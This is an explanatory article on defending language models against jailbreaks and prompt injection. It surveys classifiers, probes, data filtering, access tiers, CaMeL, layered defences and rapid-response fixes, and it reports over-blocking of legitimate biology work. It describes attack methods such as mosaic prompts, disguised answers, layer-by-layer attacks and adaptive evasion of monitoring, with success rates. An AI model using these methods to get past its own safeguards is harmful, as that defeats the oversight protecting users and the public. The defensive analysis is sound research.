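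Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that doesn't depend on codes, which they call a mosaic prompt. A user asks for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something harmful. This gets past any filter that checks each answer separately. The user needs to know how to fit the pieces together, so the method helps a knowledgeable attacker more than a beginner. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

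### Filters weaker than the model

In the most recent of these results, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter with less computing power than the model it protects can be vulnerable to jailbreaks that no amount of training will teach it to catch. Developers want weaker filters because one as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run and would raise the question of who checks the filter.

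Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. One kind involves repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n*. The puzzle's creator makes *n* by multiplying two secret primes, and anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut.

A tiny version shows how. Let *n* be 77, start with 2, and square ten times, taking the remainder each time:

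2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16

Squaring 2 ten times gives 2 to the power 1,024. The creator knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and therefore that the powers of 2 repeat every 6 × 10 = 60 steps. Since 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the answer is 2⁴, or 16. A real puzzle uses primes so large that nobody else can find them, and so many squarings that this shortcut saves an enormous amount of time. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

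In the proof, an attacker uses the answer to such a puzzle to hide a forbidden request inside an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and recover the request, but the filter does not. The filter therefore cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one and must either let both through or block both.

Ball and colleagues prove several related results, each with its own assumption.

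| Type of filter | What the proof assumes | Special condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reads prompts, runs much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | The model looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what they contain |
| Reads prompts, any efficient method | One-way functions exist | The model shares a secret key with the attacker |
| Reads prompts, any efficient method | Public-key encryption exists | The model has a public key that the attacker uses |
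| Reads answers, may run longer than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | The harm depends on a hidden message the filter can't recover |
| Rewrites prompts | A watermark that survives the rewriting exists | The model responds to the hidden mark |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message that only the holder of a private key can read. "Efficient" here means the computation required grows at a manageable rate as the input gets longer.

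These results show only what can exist. Ball and colleagues built a model for the purpose and describe its behaviour as contrived. No proof shows that an ordinary chatbot has such a weakness. The results also apply only to filters outside the model. They don't cover a safeguard classifier that reads the model's internal signals, because it has information that the filter in the proof lacks, but such a classifier isn't necessarily secure.

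### Do the cryptographic assumptions still stand?

The time-lock proof would fail in its present form if someone found a fast way to factor large numbers, because anybody could then recover the secret primes and take the shortcut. It also assumes there is no other shortcut. Neither assumption had been disproved by the end of November 2026, when rumours were circulating that someone had broken RSA, the encryption system that relies on the same kind of number. Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, rejects those rumours and says that no efficient factoring method is known.

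Recht's article also gives some reason to doubt that factoring is hard. Factoring is one of the problems for which a proposed "yes" and a proposed "no" are both easy to check. Such problems usually turn out to have efficient solutions, and Recht can now name only three that haven't. In November 2026, an OpenAI result removed some game-theory problems from that list. The case that factoring is hard therefore rests mainly on many people's failure to find a fast method, not on theory.

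A more dramatic change came in October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This was a widely used assumption about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. Ball and colleagues' proofs don't rely on the hypothesis. The new method is also far from breaking encryption. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that the method does not extend to all problems whose solutions are easy to check, because many of them become too large when translated into 3-SAT.

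P versus NP, the broader question of whether all such problems have efficient solutions, is still open, as Fortnow confirms in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). If the answer were yes, one-way functions could not exist, and all the cryptographic assumptions in the table would fail together.

If someone learned to factor numbers of a particular size, the attacker in the proof could choose larger ones. Quantum computers would break puzzles based on factoring at any size, but Ball and colleagues mention newer time-lock puzzles based on lattice problems, which researchers believe can resist quantum computers. If every known puzzle failed, one argument that filters are weak would no longer hold, but filters would still be unreliable because attackers would have the methods that already work.

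### A proof is not a price

To guarantee that a safeguard is secure, a developer would have to show that no prompt gets past it. Under the theorems' assumptions, such a prompt exists, so no test can provide that guarantee, whether its attacks are fixed or adaptive.

But the theorems don't show how hard it is to find the prompt. Wolf and colleagues' formula gives its length, and even a three-sentence prompt can be hard to find among all the possible ones. Wolf and colleagues could shorten the search by training a badly behaved copy of a model whose weights anyone can download. An outsider attacking a closed commercial model has no such copy. For dangerous technical subjects, the attacker may also lack examples of the text the method requires.

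The theorems also can't be used to distinguish a weak safeguard from a strong one. Neither of the two systems UK AISI compared offered a guarantee, but experts took hours instead of minutes to break the later one, so it would have stopped far more people. Similarly, no program can recognise all malicious software, but companies still find it worthwhile to use antivirus software to block most of it.

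The theorems are worth taking seriously even though their examples are artificial. Ball and colleagues cite a weakness in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that manage digital money) that looked contrived until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. In the encrypted-instruction attack of August 2026, as in their proof, the model can read something its filter can't.

But that attack was much simpler than the one in the proof. It needed no time-lock puzzle, because the filters did not try to decrypt the text. A filter able to decrypt the instructions could have read them, with some extra computation. An attacker might respond with a disguise that takes longer to undo, and the developer would then have to use more computation for filtering or limit what the model decodes. The theorems show that the developer can't end this contest with an outside filter much weaker than the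 model, but not which side will need more resources to continue.

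## Which defences work against an attack nobody has listed?

No developer can guarantee that a safeguard will stop every attack, but some safeguards depend much less than others on knowing the attack beforehand. A developer who can't predict how the next jailbreak will work may still know which answers would be dangerous and who has a good reason to ask for them. The table sorts the main defences by what the developer must know in advance.

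| Defence | What the developer must know in advance | Threat it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Detector fitted to known jailbreaks | What each family of attacks looks like | Copied attacks |
| Content classifier | Which content is harmful | Jailbreaks that seek dangerous technical help |
| Activation probe | How harmful and harmless requests differ inside the model | Jailbreaks hidden in very large volumes of traffic |
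| Data filtering | Which knowledge is dangerous, before training starts | Misuse of models that anyone can download |
| Access tiers | Which users are legitimate | Requests that are useful to one person and dangerous from another |
| Restricted permissions | Which actions the user's task needs | Prompt injection against agents |

### Rules about content

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented defence that checks for harmful content instead of known attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, which runs two classifiers alongside the model. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

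The training starts from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about which content to allow and which to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for instance, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block help with obtaining restricted chemicals. Anthropic then produces training examples in three steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category of the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers.
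2. Automated tools vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known techniques and generates further attacks.

The classifiers learn from all these examples and from a pool of harmless text, which reduces false positives. In principle, the classifier that checks answers can block a harmful one however the user obtained it, just as the publisher's program in the detective-novel example blocks any answer that identifies the culprit. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add rules and generate new examples without waiting for an attack.

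In practice, many detectors are trained on known attacks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare 19 earlier detectors in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* and classify 13 of them, including Constitutional Classifiers, as needing examples of jailbreaks.

Sharma and colleagues tested how the classifiers handle unfamiliar attacks, using 5,681 attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. These attempts used techniques and text changes that had been left out of the training, and some were entirely new. According to Anthropic, 86% of the attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. No single technique worked on all ten questions. Larger classifiers did better, and larger versions of the classifier that reads requests also had a smaller gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

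This is good evidence that the classifiers can withstand attacks nobody had named in advance, but the test was static. Although some attempts targeted classifier-guarded systems in general, nobody adapted them to these classifiers.

Anthropic also ran a bounty programme, in which about 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. No reported jailbreak got it to answer all ten target questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The improved classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested on the 5,681 attempts refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model alone, and used 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic later reported that a bounty programme for the first generation of classifiers had produced one universal jailbreak.

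The participants got their best results mostly by rewording questions to look innocent and by getting very long answers, which raised their scores from the automated grader. Several well-known universal techniques, including long-context examples, did not appear in the successful reports. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading was easier to beat than the classifiers.

### Reading the question with the answer

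Further testing exposed two broad weaknesses in the first design. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scatter a request through harmless material, and attacks that disguise the answer so that it makes sense only beside the question. Each classifier checked only one half of the conversation, and each half could look innocent. The classifiers missed harmful content because they could not recognise it, not because the rules about content were at fault. For example, a filter that reads only the answer "Rain is likely in Leeds" cannot detect that the sentence is code for a murderer's name.

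Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Red-teamers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. The rate fell by half, but with so few cases, the old rate would still produce two or fewer vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries about a fifth of the time.

Disguise also makes a jailbroken model less useful to the attacker, because a model that has to write in a disguised form often reasons less well. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 on a test of graduate-level science. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other, on questions where guessing would score about 25%. The difference between the two suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that reduces performance even less.

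The exchange classifier took a lot of compute to run, so Anthropic put a lighter check in front of it. This first check screens every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to the stronger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because the first check doesn't refuse anything itself.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first design | Ordinary traffic refused |
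|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe inside the model | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the last system's refusal rate is 87% lower than the original's (0.05% versus 0.38%). But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so most of the improvement probably came from changes such as the choice of thresholds.

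Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts on the last system, and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated method that had defeated safeguards of this kind at both Anthropic and OpenAI. UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each conversation. Its own accounts were exempt from bans, but it says ordinary accounts would probably have been banned after repeated flags. This kind of monitoring can detect that someone is searching for an attack, even if nobody knows what the attack looks like.

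### Signals inside the model

The lightweight check in Anthropic's newest system is an activation probe. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program, sometimes just a weighted sum, trained to detect harmful text from these numbers. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

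Probes could plausibly work on unfamiliar attacks because the model has to interpret a disguised request in order to answer it. If the activations reflect the request's meaning, a probe can detect that meaning however the request is worded. The experiments only partly support this.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, partly because averaging scores over a long prompt can hide the harmful part. Suppose a probe gives each harmless token a score of −1 and each harmful token a score of 5, and flags any prompt whose average is above zero. If 50 of a prompt's 100 tokens are harmful, the average is 2 and the probe flags it. If the same 50 tokens are in a prompt of 10,000, the average is −0.97 and the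 probe doesn't flag it.

Kramár and colleagues used the highest scores instead of the average, so harmless text could no longer dilute the signal. They also combined a probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged only the cases where the probe was uncertain. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini. But the researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and that ordinary jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remain a problem.

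Some detectors that read activations depend heavily on known attacks. JBShield flags a prompt only if it finds two signals together, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking. The developer sets the second signal separately for each family of jailbreaks, so the family must already be known. Its inventors reported that optimised suffixes never succeeded against it in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) adapted the suffixes to the detector and succeeded 46% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53% in the strongest. The attacker had to suppress only one of the two signals.

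The same researchers proposed a replacement that compares signals across several layers of the model and needs no jailbreak examples. Their best adaptive attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. Zhang and colleagues also built a detector without jailbreak examples. It learns how harmless prompts move through the model and flags anything that moves differently. It caught 95% of ordinary jailbreaks on one model and 85% of adaptive ones on another. HiddenDetect, an older detector they attacked the same way, caught almost none.

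These results suggest that learning what is normal prepares a defence better for unknown attacks than learning what past attacks looked like. However, both teams tested their own defences, and JBShield also looked excellent until somebody else attacked it. False positives matter too. Zhang and colleagues set their detector to flag 5% of harmless prompts. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, it would wrongly flag 50,000. Anthropic's newest system has a refusal rate of 0.05%, which would produce about 500 wrong refusals even if every refusal were a mistake.

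### A margin for small breaches

A developer who expects some attacks to get past the classifier can use a safety margin to limit what those attacks reach. With this margin, the classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless.

Suppose a classifier rates every request from 0 to 100 for danger, and the truly dangerous ones score 80 or more. If it blocks everything from 80 upwards, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 10 points lets through dangerous requests that scored 80 to 89. If it blocks everything from 50 upwards, the same jailbreak lets through only requests that scored 50 to 59, which aren't dangerous. With this 30-point margin, the classifier still blocks every dangerous request when a jailbreak lowers scores by 30 points or less, even if the developer has never seen that kind of jailbreak.

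A stronger trick that lowered scores by 60 points would let every dangerous request through despite the margin, and nobody can know in advance how far an undiscovered class of attack will lower them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) similarly distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which stay inside the margin or reach ambiguous requests, from narrow harmful ones and from universal ones. Anthropic classed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 as minor.

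Narrow jailbreaks may also be less useful than they look, because a dangerous project usually has many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful red-teamer, who got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because it works on nearly every step, and a patient attacker who can find the missing steps elsewhere can also get around it.

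The margin also restricts legitimate users. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* judged its filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced narrower rules, which reduced blocked biology requests by about 85%. Fable 5 still hands questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, which is less skilled in biology. Users therefore get an answer instead of a refusal, but Anthropic acknowledges that the handover makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research.

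### Removing the knowledge

With all the defences described so far, the model could still give the dangerous answer if an attacker got through. Data filtering is meant to prevent this by removing dangerous material from the model's training text. A jailbreak can then still get the model to comply, but its answer will contain little dangerous information.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on small models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch. They searched every document for words associated with biological threats, and a classifier decided whether to remove those with two or more. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version removed every document with two or more of the words, which was about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models scored much lower on questions related to biological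 threats, and no worse on unrelated subjects.

Filtering training data is most useful for models whose weights anyone can download. Users can run such a model without any classifiers and train it further to remove its refusals, often within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models still knew less about the removed subject than an unfiltered model. Circuit Breakers, a safeguard added after training, became ineffective even when the further training used harmless encyclopedia articles.

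When the prompt included a scientific passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered as well as unfiltered ones. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may add little if an attacker can find the material with a search tool. That is less reassuring if the attacker needs help to understand the material.

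Filtering might also fall outside the theorem by Wolf and colleagues, which does not cover behaviour that is completely absent from a model. It is uncertain whether filtering removes behaviour that thoroughly, because the tests used questions about related but harmless facts, and a much more capable model might infer the missing information from the biology that remains. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective in protein models, which work with biological sequences instead of ordinary language, but that its effects would not necessarily survive further training.

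With filtering, the developer has to choose what to remove before training begins, and correcting a mistake may mean training the model again. Legitimate researchers can't get the removed knowledge from the model either. Filtering also suits biology better than computer security, because attackers and defenders both need to find weaknesses in software, and a model that can't find them will be a poor programmer.

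### Vetting the users

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could restore some of the removed knowledge by keeping it in a separate database, which the model could consult only for trusted users. Anyone else who jailbroke the model would get nothing from the database.

Managed access is a form of access tier, where what a user can do depends on who the user is. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes sorting tools by risk, setting criteria for legitimate users and verifying that applicants meet them. According to the framework, managed access also makes it easier to oversee how people use the tools. Tiers suit questions that a vaccine researcher and a weapons maker might ask in the same words, since no classifier can tell from the text which of them is asking.

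How much an access tier protects against a new jailbreak depends on what it withholds. Anthropic gives trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. An outsider who completely defeated Fable 5's safeguards would therefore gain much the same capabilities. The tier helps indirectly, because Anthropic can be stricter with the public when professionals can get access another way. A tier that withholds the model itself, or the database in O'Brien and colleagues' proposal, would still protect it if every classifier failed.

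Vetting takes time and may exclude people without an institution behind them. Attackers can get hold of a vetted account. Outsiders may also be able to rebuild what the tier withholds. UK AISI has tested whether AI coding agents can recreate published biological tools from limited information. If they can, controlling access to the originals would achieve less.

### Limiting what an agent can do

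A developer can limit the harm from a successful prompt injection by restricting the agent's actions. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two language models.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to read a page of kettle reviews and email a summary to her sister. Hidden text on the page tells the assistant to send the user's contacts to a stranger. CaMeL handles the task like this:

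1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program to fetch the page, summarise it and email the summary to the sister.
2. A second model reads the page and writes the summary. It has no access to email or any other tool.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks this record against fixed rules before every action, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, explains.

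The hidden text reaches only the second model, which can't send anything. The planning model never reads the text, so it makes no difference whether it is in verse, in code or in a form nobody has thought of. That is why CaMeL's results hardly changed when Ma and colleagues replaced a fixed attack with generated ones. The attacker can still influence the content of the summary, for example by making it praise a bad kettle.

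The protection depends on every part of the system keeping the two kinds of text separate. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected several agents that each used CaMeL. One agent included text from a database in its instructions to another, which trusted the text and sent private data to an outsider. On their benchmark, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. A tester who saw only the 0.2% would have missed this basic design flaw. A version of CaMeL that labels untrusted text when it moves between agents reduced the rate to 0.0%.

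These designs make agents less flexible. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which Willison quotes, says that they deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. If a user tells an agent to do whatever an email asks, the agent has nothing to plan from. The loss can be small for more predictable tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo's tasks as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their own version reduced the strongest models' performance only slightly.

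CaMeL offers no protection against jailbreaks. It trusts the user's request completely, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

### Do layers multiply?

Since every defence has gaps, developers combine several, an approach known as defence in depth. The hope is that an attack that gets past one layer will fail at the next. Suppose there are three layers and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

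0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the same attacks defeat every layer, the second and third layers add nothing, and 10% of attacks still get through. The table shows some cases in between. In every row, each layer alone misses 10% of attacks, and failures are independent except for the attacks that defeat all three layers by the same means.

| Attacks that defeat all three layers by the same means | Attacks that get through in total |
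|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

Even if only one attack in a hundred has this property, about eleven times as many attacks get through as would if the layers failed independently. A new class of attack is especially worrying because developers may have trained all the layers on the same older classes.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the prompts from their bounty programme to measure the effect of adding layers of defence to one of Anthropic's models.

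| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Trained refusals | about 14% |
| Refusals and a classifier for requests | 2% |
| Refusals and classifiers for requests and answers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because the red-teamers had often changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer very harmful. The classifier for requests stopped about six-sevenths of the attacks that got past the refusals, and the classifier for answers stopped three-quarters of the rest. The researchers did not report results on the same prompts for each classifier alone as well as for both together, so we can't tell from these figures whether the classifiers' failures were independent.

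In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI and UK AISI ran a more demanding test. They put classifiers for requests and answers around Qwen3-14B, an open model. On a set of clearly harmful requests, three ordinary kinds of attack never succeeded against the best version of this defence, but an attack designed to defeat its layers one after another succeeded 71% of the time. An attack of the same kind, developed on different safeguards without any access to the target, succeeded 33% of the time.

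These safeguards were much simpler than commercial ones, so the 71% figure is weak evidence of how often Claude or ChatGPT would fail. Lenient settings don't explain the result, however, because McKenzie and colleagues had set their classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than would be practical in most products. The attack behind the 71% figure assumed that the attacker could tell which layer had blocked a request. Developers can make that harder by giving the same response whichever layer blocks the request.

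Layers are more likely to fail independently if they rely on different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less about jailbreak attempts than two separate classifiers did. The first pair also stopped more attacks when combined, although the researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the same data they used to test it. The probe and the classifier had learned from similar examples, so the difference probably came from the information available to each.

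For the same reason, it helps to combine defences that don't all read text. A new disguise might fool every classifier at once, but it wouldn't get an anonymous user through vetting or restore knowledge that the developer had filtered out. A bug in shared software can still undermine such a system. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, one apparent universal jailbreak exploited a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered a stop.

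## How quickly can tests and safeguards catch up with a new class?

Any of these defences can fail against a new class of attack, so developers also need to repair failures quickly. Before a repair can begin, someone other than the attackers has to discover the jailbreak and report it to the developer. The developer then builds a fix and retests the safeguards to check that the fix works and doesn't block too many harmless requests.

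### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from the first misuse of an attack to a working fix. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Step | What happens | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Attackers use the jailbreak until an outside researcher notices it | 12 |
| Reporting | The researcher writes it up and the developer confirms it | 2 |
| Fix | The developer retrains a classifier | 1 |
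| Retest | The developer tests the new classifier and deploys it | 3 |
| Exposure window | | 18 |

Retraining the classifier in an hour instead of a day would shorten the window by less than a day, but halving the discovery time would save six days. If the retest shows that the fix stops only the original wording, the developer has to repeat the last two steps, and the window grows to 22 days.

The window can also be zero. The last three steps take six days here, so a researcher who finds the attack six days before anyone misuses it gives the developer just enough time to complete them. But a developer can't force a fix onto copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so those copies may stay vulnerable indefinitely.

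Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives figures for how long it takes to fix vulnerabilities in the company's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025, the company could often fix one in 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers. It expected to need weeks or months if an attack exposed a fundamental weakness, as a new class might.

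Anthropic also expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or about 37 to 73 days a year. If each jailbreak stayed open for five days, that limit would allow roughly 7 to 15 of them a year. The forecast could therefore prove wrong if attackers found jailbreaks more often, even with Anthropic fixing each one just as quickly. It excludes jailbreaks that their finders keep secret, which Anthropic considers less likely to matter because an attacker would have to find one well before the many people looking for bounties or publicity.

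The harm done before safeguards catch up depends on the kind of misuse. Anthropic assumes that a weapons project would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so short periods of access would give the project only interrupted help. It acknowledges that someone might instead get a detailed plan quickly and carry it out without the model.

### Hearing about an attack

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses, which can speed up discovery and reporting. In 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. It calculated that a skilled person who earned the top payment in 50 hours would make $520 an hour. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* aims partly to give people a single legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public. Bounties can also start before release. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*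 offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system.

Anthropic also planned to run its monitoring software on the bounty participants' traffic. This is a sensible way to measure the discovery step, because it shows whether the company would have noticed a jailbreak that nobody reported.

Someone who finds a narrow jailbreak with a new mechanism has little reason to report it to a bounty programme that pays only for universal ones. They might also be able to sell it for more elsewhere. Anthropic hires companies to watch public forums and black markets, and says it may raise its payments if universal jailbreaks turn out to be worth more than the bounty.

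Monitoring across many requests, which UK AISI recommends, can sometimes detect an attack while the attacker is still developing it. Many automated attacks send thousands of slightly different prompts and keep the changes that help. In November 2026, a team that included UK AISI staff tested a defence that looks for this pattern (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*). The defence grouped prompts with similar meanings, whichever account they came from. Harmless users also send similar requests, so a second language model judged whether each large group looked like an attack. If so, the defence blocked every later prompt in that group.

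The grouping reduced the success rate of UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking from 77% to 0%, and that of an older method, PAIR, from 80% to 9%. However, the researchers showed that attackers who adapt to this kind of defence can evade it, with success rates of up to 100%.

Such monitoring could still give a developer early warning of attackers who haven't adapted. OpenAI says its prompt injection monitors can catch people testing attacks on its platform before they use them on anyone. It can also update these monitors quickly to block newly discovered attacks.

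### From one example to a fix

A filter that nobody has updated may be of little use against an unfamiliar attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports a small test in which Llama Guard, a widely used safeguard classifier from Meta, blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts. When the researchers disguised the same prompts in three ways that were not in the classifier's training data, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%.

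The developer could train the filter on the new attack, but may have seen only one or two examples of it. To get more, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed having a language model summarise how an observed jailbreak works and write many similar ones aimed at other forbidden subjects. The developer then trains the filter on these variants and on harmless prompts.

The tests covered six kinds of jailbreak, including long-context examples and multi-turn escalation, with three language models behind the filter. The filter was trained on one successful example of each kind and up to 1,000 generated variants. On average, this reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6% and of modified versions by 93.6%. When the filter was trained only on the observed examples, about 12% of all attacks succeeded, compared with 1.3% when it also had the variants.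 Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly.

However, the modified versions belonged to the same classes as the original attacks. One used more examples in a long-context attack, and another used a different code. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can generalise from one attack to close variants, but not that the training prepares a filter for a new mechanism. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. They warn that quick repairs may not be enough when a single answer could cause great harm.

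Anthropic tried the same method on about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming, split by date. Training on variants of the earlier half reduced the success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. This is a more realistic test, because the later prompts came from people who were still trying new ideas. But they were not attacking the retrained classifier, so they could not adapt to it. The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless material, with false positives on one set of difficult biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

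*Self-Evolving Defense*, published in September 2026, avoids retraining altogether. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, describe a system that learns written rules from its failures:

1. After each task, a language model acting as judge decides whether the protected model did something harmful.
2. If it did, the system writes a rule that describes the warning signs and the right response.
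3. The system merges similar rules and adds general ones that cover several specific cases.
4. Before each new task, it finds the most relevant rules and adds them to the model's instructions.

Le and colleagues tested Self-Evolving Defense against two automated attackers that revise their prompts after each failure. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which each attacker succeeded, first with no added defence, then with Self-Evolving Defense.

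| Protected model | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.0% → 17.8% | 50.0% → 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.3% → 7.1% | 15.6% → 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 19.4% → 10.4% | 28.1% → 10.5% |

On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two attackers still succeeded 79.7% and 35.2% of the time against the best of four other defences. The improvement was smaller on the two models that were already harder to break.

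The rules remained useful after the system stopped learning. In a separate run on GLM-5.2, X-Teaming succeeded on 23.4% of requests without the defence, 13.4% when Le and colleagues stopped the system from writing new rules after the first 100 requests, and 9.4% when they let it continue. The attacker stayed the same throughout, so this doesn't show how well the old rules would work against a different class of attack. Le and colleagues say the defence may work less well on attacks that differ substantially from earlier ones.

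The system also learns from an attack only after the attack has succeeded. If the judge misses a harmful answer, which is a particular risk with a new class, the system writes no rule. The rules can also block legitimate work. In one test, 14 rules learned from 11 harmful episodes raised refusals of harmless tasks from 0% to 5.1%.

The next table compares how long different repairs take once the developer has an example of the attack.

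| Repair | Time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Add a written rule to the model's instructions | Ready for a later task | Le and colleagues |
| Train a classifier on generated variants | 30–40 minutes, plus 1–2 hours of testing and sometimes days to deploy | Anthropic |
| Adjust existing classifiers in other ways | Often 1–10 days | Anthropic |
| Develop a new kind of defence | Weeks to months | Anthropic |

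If a new rule or classifier can stop an attack, discovering the attack and deploying the fix are therefore now likely to take longer than building the fix.

### Renewing the tests

A developer can fix a weakness long before the standard tests include it. Until then, nobody can use those tests to check whether other models have the same weakness. Two projects try to make updating a test suite nearly automatic.

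In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) generated a new set of prompts from published attack algorithms. They ran the algorithms on 200 forbidden requests from HarmBench, using four small open models as targets. They then tried the resulting prompts on all four models and kept the 500 that jailbroke the most models. Four of the algorithms produced single-message attacks, and another four produced a separate multi-turn test.

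The table shows how the single-message prompts performed on ten other models. The last column gives the share of model pairs that each test could clearly tell apart.

| Prompts | Average success rate | Requests included | Model pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.4% | 100% | 75.6% |
| Best single attack algorithm | 69.9% | 98.5% | 77.8% |
| 500 chosen at random from the new prompts | 53.1% | 95% | 86.7% |
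| 500 that broke the most models | 81.8% | 77.5% | 71.1% |
| 500 chosen to include every request | 73.3% | 100% | 84.4% |

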